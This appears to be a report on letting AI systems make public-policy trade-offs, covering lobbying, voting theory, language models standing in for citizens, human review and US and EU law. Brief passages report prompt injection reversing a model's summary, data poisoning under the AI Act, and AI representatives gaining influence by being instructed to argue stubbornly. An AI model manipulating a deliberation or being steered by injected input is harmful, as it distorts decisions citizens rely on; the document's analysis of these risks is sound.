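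An AI system is probably harder to influence than an official when it measures something or applies a settled rule, as long as someone independent controls the records. The Kenyan experiment measured how much people gamed an automated rule, but not how well a loan officer would have resisted the same people. For inspections, the answer depends largely on whether firms can test the system in private.

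Researchers could detect false pollution readings in China because satellites had measured the same air, but no instrument will show that a system setting a pollution limit has started giving slightly more weight to industry's costs. The same is true of an official, but journalists can ask her whom she met, and voters can remove the politician who appointed her. A system that chooses between competing aims is therefore probably easier than an official to influence without anyone noticing, though this conclusion comes from reasoning rather than a measured comparison.

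A direct test would give lobbyists the same budget and assign them at random to influence either officials or a system in otherwise identical cases. Existing experiments can't substitute for it. The study of prompt injection counted how often an attack reversed a small model's summary, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured how many points a conversation shifted the views of a member of the public.

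Requiring approval from both an official and an AI system can make harmful lobbying either less or more likely to succeed. Suppose a lobbyist has a 10 per cent chance of influencing each of them, independently. If a permit needs both approvals, a company that should be refused has a 1 per cent chance of getting one. But if a new pollution limit needs both approvals, a company that wants to block it has to influence only one of them, so its chance of success rises to 19 per cent.

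## Who should set the trade-offs, and what should stay with people?

Somebody has to decide what an AI system will maximise, and lobbyists can approach that person even if they can't bribe the software. A government could divide this responsibility in several ways. Elected bodies could set the weight given to each goal, or officials could choose from options the system has found. The government could also ask the public how to weight the goals, or let the system act only where several reasonable objectives lead to the same decision.

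### Elected bodies fix the weights

The best argument for letting a council or parliament set the weights is that voters can remove its members. Lobbyists can press for different weights, but their opponents will know which ones to defend.

Santoro separates administrative errors, such as a badly calibrated model, from political ones, such as never deciding how much fairness should count against efficiency. Engineers can correct the first kind, but elected officials should answer for the second. He wants governments to set limits before a system runs, including what it may optimise, when it must pass a case to a person, and how far its performance can fall before someone reviews it or shuts it down. A council could add minimum standards for the aims it can't measure.

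The main weakness is that a weight's effect depends on technical details that councillors rarely see. Suppose the council counts each year of waiting as three points, so family B leads family A by 38 points to 36. The supplier then updates the model and every risk estimate doubles, A's from 30 to 60 per cent and B's from 20 to 40. Family A now leads by 66 to 58. The update has halved the importance of waiting relative to risk without a council vote.

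In *Regulating by Robot*, a study of how American law applies to machine learning in government, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) warn that junior analysts may make such choices without realising how far the effects reach. Senior officials, who answer to politicians and the public, may not understand the details well enough to notice. A council that wants to control the trade-off therefore has to approve the proxy and its scale as well as the weight, and require a new vote when an update changes where many families rank.

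### The system finds the options and officials choose

Councillors who can't agree on how much weight to give each goal can still use software to discard bad options. Suppose a city is considering five routes for a bypass. Software estimates how many minutes each route would save the average driver and how many homes the city would have to demolish to build it.

| Route | Minutes saved | Homes demolished | Result |
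|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 60 | Stays on the list |
| Q | 9 | 20 | Stays on the list |
| R | 8 | 35 | Removed, because Q is better on both counts |
| S | 4 | 0 | Stays on the list |
| T | 3 | 10 | Removed, because S is better on both counts |

An option is *dominated* if another is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. If only time and homes matter, nobody has a reason to prefer R to Q, whatever weights they use. The three remaining routes are *efficient*, because the city can't do better than any of them on one count without doing worse on the other. Choosing Q over S means demolishing 20 homes to save each driver five more minutes, and the officials have to decide whether that is worth it.

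This arrangement works better than a formula when the aims have no common measure. The software can search and calculate without a figure for how many minutes one home is worth, and two councillors can both vote for Q even if they would never agree on that figure.

But the table contains only what someone has measured. If R is the only route that avoids an old burial ground, it isn't worse than Q in every respect, but officials can't choose it if they never see it. So the city should keep the removed routes available, with the reason for each removal, and check whether any does better on an aim the table leaves out.

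The list can also become too long to use. If 1,000 plans had unrelated, random scores on two aims, about seven would be efficient on average. With five aims, about 157 would be. Someone then has to shorten the list, and that person makes many of the trade-offs. A lobbyist whose preferred route is dominated can also ask for another aim to be added, one on which that route scores well. That would put the route back on the list, although officials would still have to choose it.

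### The public supplies the weights

An agency could instead ask residents what the weights should be. It might show pairs of invented families to 1,000 randomly chosen residents, ask which family in each pair should get the flat, and infer from each person's choices how much weight they give to a year of waiting. The best argument for this is that the people who live under a policy help to set its terms. They can also express a view on a single trade-off, whereas in an election they have to choose between whole party programmes.

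The main weakness is that the agency must combine conflicting answers. If half the sample thinks a year of waiting is worth one point and the other half thinks five, the mean is three, which nobody in the sample believes. Anyone who knows the agency will take the mean also has a reason to exaggerate, like the groups that asked for extreme pollution limits.

The agency could avoid asking for numbers and have people rank the options, but this leads to a different problem. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about methods that turn individual rankings into a single ranking for the group. It applies when there are at least two people and three options, and when the method has to give a consistent result whatever rankings people submit. No such method can meet all of these conditions:

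- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

Suppose three residents rank the bypass routes P, Q, S, and two rank them Q, S, P. In a vote between P and Q, P wins by three to two. But suppose the city scores each route by the share of its pairwise comparisons that it wins. P beats Q in three comparisons out of five and S in three out of five, so it scores 60 per cent. Q beats P in two out of five and S in all five, so it scores 70 per cent. Including S, which every resident ranks below Q, has moved Q ahead of P, which breaks the second condition.

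Majority votes between pairs of options meet that condition but may not produce a ranking. If one resident ranks the routes P, Q, S, a second ranks them Q, S, P, and a third ranks them S, P, Q, then a majority prefers P to Q, Q to S, and S to P.

Arrow's theorem rules out a voting method that works perfectly for every possible set of rankings. It doesn't show that elections are meaningless or that every method is equally bad. Majority cycles can't occur if the number of voters is odd and they all have single-peaked preferences, as they might over a pollution limit. The theorem also covers only methods that use rankings. A method that uses strength of feeling can avoid this result, but it requires comparing one person's feelings with another's and dealing with people who exaggerate.

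The theorem applies to an AI system that combines people's rankings just as it does to a parliament, so it gives no reason to prefer software to politicians. An agency should publish its list of options and its counting method before it collects any answers, because changing either can change the result.

### Language models that answer for citizens

Few people have time to answer questions about every policy. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can answer for them.

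Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, reports an experiment that he and two colleagues first published in 2024. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained several language models on the choices of half the volunteers, together with personal details such as age, education, location and political views. They then tested whether the models could predict the other half's choices from their personal details.

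The most accurate model, LLaMA-2, predicted about 77 per cent of the choices correctly. GPT-3.5, Mistral and Falcon predicted 69 or 70 per cent. Guessing would have been right half the time. The models usually did better than a simple rule that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. That rule can't predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, but the models predicted between 65 and 77 per cent of them correctly.

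At 77 per cent accuracy, the system still gets almost one choice in four wrong. Its only information about these volunteers was their personal details, so it would give the same answer for two people with the same profile even if they disagreed. These models were small by 2026 standards, and newer ones may do better, particularly if they learn from a person's own past choices.

The predictions were more useful for estimating the views of the whole group. The researchers compared each proposal's popularity in a small random sample with its popularity among all 267 volunteers. A sample of 5 per cent, or about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation. When they added a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers, this rose to about 75 per cent. With a sample of 25 per cent, adding predictions gained only seven to ten percentage points. An agency that could interview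 more people would therefore have less need for the model.

Errors don't always cancel out in a total, because a model may misjudge some groups more than others. All six of the trained models predicted the choices of liberals more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and did better for people with a college education than for those without one. Suppose 60 per cent of residents support a policy. If a model is right about 60 per cent of the supporters and 80 per cent of the opponents, it will report support of only 44 per cent:

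0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44

The model would be right about 68 per cent of individuals and wrong about what the majority wants.

### A trial of AI representatives

A stand-in can also ask a person for her views and then argue for them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial from November 2026 in which 746 people in the United States took part in decisions on AI policy. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, an AI company. Each decision divided a budget among four priorities. In the decision on privacy, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and personal ownership of data.

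Every participant tried three procedures in random order. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other members of the public. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the policy itself, using invented interviews for the other members of the public.

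Participants gave direct discussion an average satisfaction score of 7.6 out of 10, the AI representative 6.9 and the single system 6.1. They rated direct discussion and the AI representative about equally fair. Anthis and colleagues say that representatives closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct discussion, but that figure comes from one of their three satisfaction measures. The effect sizes they report for the other two give about 58 and 40 per cent.

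Even in the trial's direct discussions, the participant was the only human, so the trial did not compare AI representatives with a real citizens' assembly. When the researchers asked people to compare an AI representative with a discussion among humans, opinion was evenly split. Satisfaction is a limited test of a public procedure, since people can enjoy a process that leads to a bad decision. People who send a representative also have less opportunity to change their minds. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly, compared with 13.9 when an agent spoke for them.

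Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions in which language models played both the citizens and their agents. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched the one each simulated citizen wanted. Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers, and when they spoke later. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those based on Mistral Large had the least.

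The procedure is therefore not strategyproof. A campaign group could advise its members to tell their agents to be stubborn and write at length, and a wealthy participant might pay for a more persuasive model. But agents that asked for more than their participants really wanted had less influence than agents that gave honest numbers. An agency could give everyone the same model and word limit, but stopping people from telling their agents to be uncooperative would be harder. About 80 per cent of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

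The agents may also have agreed too easily. Before using budgets, the researchers ran 1,000 simulated discussions in which agents drafted a policy. The agents agreed at the earliest possible point in every discussion, so the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. A government that asked AI representatives for a statement of principles might get a similarly quick consensus and mistake it for agreement among its citizens.

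### The system acts only where reasonable objectives agree

The last arrangement doesn't require anyone to choose a single set of weights. Suppose the council accepts that a year of waiting could reasonably be worth two to three points. Family E has a 35 per cent risk and has waited five years.

| Family | Points if a year is worth two | Points if a year is worth three |
|---|---|---|
| E | 45 | 50 |
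| A | 34 | 36 |
| B | 32 | 38 |

E comes first at both ends of the range of weights. Points rise in a straight line with the weight, so E also comes first at every weight in between. The system can therefore offer E a flat without settling how much waiting is worth. The order of A and B depends on the weight, so the system passes the choice between them to a person or to a lottery.

The best argument for this arrangement is that it delegates only cases where the disputed value judgement makes no difference. If Broome is right that "better" is vague, the system acts only when one family's claim is definitely stronger. The arrangement is also more cautious than planning for the worst case, which always selects a policy, even when reasonable people would choose differently.

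However, someone still has to decide which objectives are reasonable. Suppose family F has a 15 per cent risk and has waited 11 years. Family E beats F at every weight in the council's range. At six points per year of waiting, though, F beats E by 81 to 65, so if a lobbyist persuades the council that this weight is also reasonable, the system can no longer decide between them. Narrowing the range lets the system decide more cases, but it hides a contested choice about which objectives are reasonable.

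Deadlock can also favour one side. If a new pollution limit needs two approvals, a manufacturer that prefers the old limit needs only to get one objective that favours it onto the list. The government should therefore decide in advance who takes over when the objectives disagree, and set a deadline for them to act. The arrangement works best where cases are numerous and similar and the goals are fairly clear. Danielsson and Uthemann's six criteria also favour these conditions.

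### Does human review catch a system's mistakes?

Whichever arrangement a government chooses, it will probably promise that a person can overrule the system, but a reviewer can introduce errors as well as correct them. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of the errors but also overturns 90 of the 900 correct decisions, so the number of errors rises from 100 to 150. To improve on the system while still correcting 40 errors, she would have to overturn fewer than 40 of the 900 correct decisions, or about 4 per cent.

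Review becomes harder to justify as the system improves. If the system made only 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and the reviewer again caught 40 per cent of them, she would correct eight. To reduce the total number of mistakes, she would have to overturn fewer than eight of the 980 correct decisions, or less than 1 per cent.

Experiments have found that people often use an algorithm's advice poorly. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict the risk that defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. Even after seeing an algorithm's risk score, the workers predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone. They were also poor at judging the algorithm's accuracy and their own. These workers had less training and far less responsibility than judges, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about courts.

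The pattern also appears outside bail decisions. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. As AI systems become more capable, human reviewers may therefore add less on tasks that have a right answer.

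Child welfare screening in Allegheny County is a more encouraging example. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that a technical fault had made the county's software show staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could judge a case without relying on the score.

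Green (2022) surveyed government policies on human oversight and concluded that people often can't do what these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies then make faulty systems seem acceptable and let agencies and developers shift the blame to front-line staff. Before an agency adopts a system, he wants it to show that the system suits the task and to provide evidence that its staff can oversee it. He thinks the public should then be able to examine that case. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) similarly urges American states to ask whether to use AI at all before discussing how to use it.

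The Allegheny case suggests when review can work, though it doesn't refute Green. Reviewers need information that the system didn't use or may have got wrong, enough time to consider it, and the freedom to disagree without being punished. An agency can test whether these conditions are enough, for example by planting 50 files with known mistakes among a month's cases, then counting how many mistakes its staff catch and how many correct decisions they reverse.

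No such test exists for a trade-off. A reviewer who reverses the order of families A and B has only used a different weight, and her colleague may use another. Human judgement is more useful earlier, when a council chooses the aims and weights, and later, in cases that the council didn't foresee or in which its accepted objectives conflict. People should also hear appeals, because a family may have a reason for an exception that no form covers.

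### American law on delegation

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which can give agencies discretion only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. Courts have accepted principles as broad as acting in the public interest. Coglianese and Lehr argue that a law allowing an agency to use machine learning should pass this test easily, because an algorithm can't run without an objective function, which is much more precise than "the public interest".

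A possible objection is that courts strongly dislike laws that hand rule-making to private companies, so they might dislike handing it to a machine even more. Coglianese and Lehr reply that an algorithm has no private interests and works like a measuring instrument, and that officials still specify its goal and can reject its results. They cite a case in which a court let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rely on a private company's measurements of radio audiences. The FCC itself still decided whether a proposed combination of stations served the public interest.

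This reasoning is persuasive for a system that measures or predicts something, or that applies weights officials have set. It is much weaker when an agency tells a language model only to do what is best for society, because the model then has to decide what "best" includes and how much weight each part gets.

In 2017, Coglianese and Lehr also considered agencies that adopt an algorithm without explicit permission from Congress. Their argument there relied partly on *Chevron*, the doctrine that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court has since overruled *Chevron* (May and Myers, 2026, *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement*), so an agency that reads an old statute as permission to automate can expect less deference from the courts.

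The intelligible-principle test survived in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, where the U.S. Supreme Court restated it as a requirement that Congress make clear both the general policy and the limits of the agency's power. The case concerned a fund for telecommunications services that a private company helps to run. The Court ruled 6–3 that neither Congress nor the FCC had given away its power improperly, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund* (2025). The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, also called *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, notes that the Court has struck down statutes on these grounds only twice, both times in 1935. This record doesn't directly settle whether an AI system may exercise the discretion, but it suggests that a clear statute would be fairly safe from a nondelegation challenge.

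People who lose a benefit also have a right to fair procedure. Courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistaken decision and the government's interest, including cost. Coglianese and Lehr think that an accurate algorithm could do well under this test, although courts have set no clear threshold for accuracy. They found that courts treated an error rate of about 19 per cent as a slight risk in one case and a rate of about 12 per cent as a high risk in another. The test is less helpful for choices between aims, which have no error rate.

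### European law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, is more restrictive. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most to governments, because a parliament can use it to authorise automated decisions about benefits or taxes.

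In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22's limits on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk approve every result. The case concerned a German company that calculates credit scores. The court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could cover a public agency whose staff almost always follow a system's advice.

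The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. The proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the change. In October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position for the wider package. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* mentions no change to Article 22 in that position, and says talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed on its own.

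Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use a system must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties match some of the conditions for effective review, but they don't include measuring whether an agency's reviewers catch mistakes.

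Article 15, which covers accuracy and security, requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, which could cover prompt injection.

Governments don't have to meet these duties yet, because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. The original date for the high-risk rules was 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

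The GDPR and the AI Act are better suited to decisions about individuals than to choices between public aims. A family could invoke Article 22 of the GDPR if software refused it housing support, and the AI Act lists systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. That list doesn't include setting a national pollution limit or dividing a transport budget, which aren't normally decisions about one person. Article 15 of the AI Act is aimed at attacks on a system, so it wouldn't stop a manufacturer from openly persuading a ministry to give clean air less weight.
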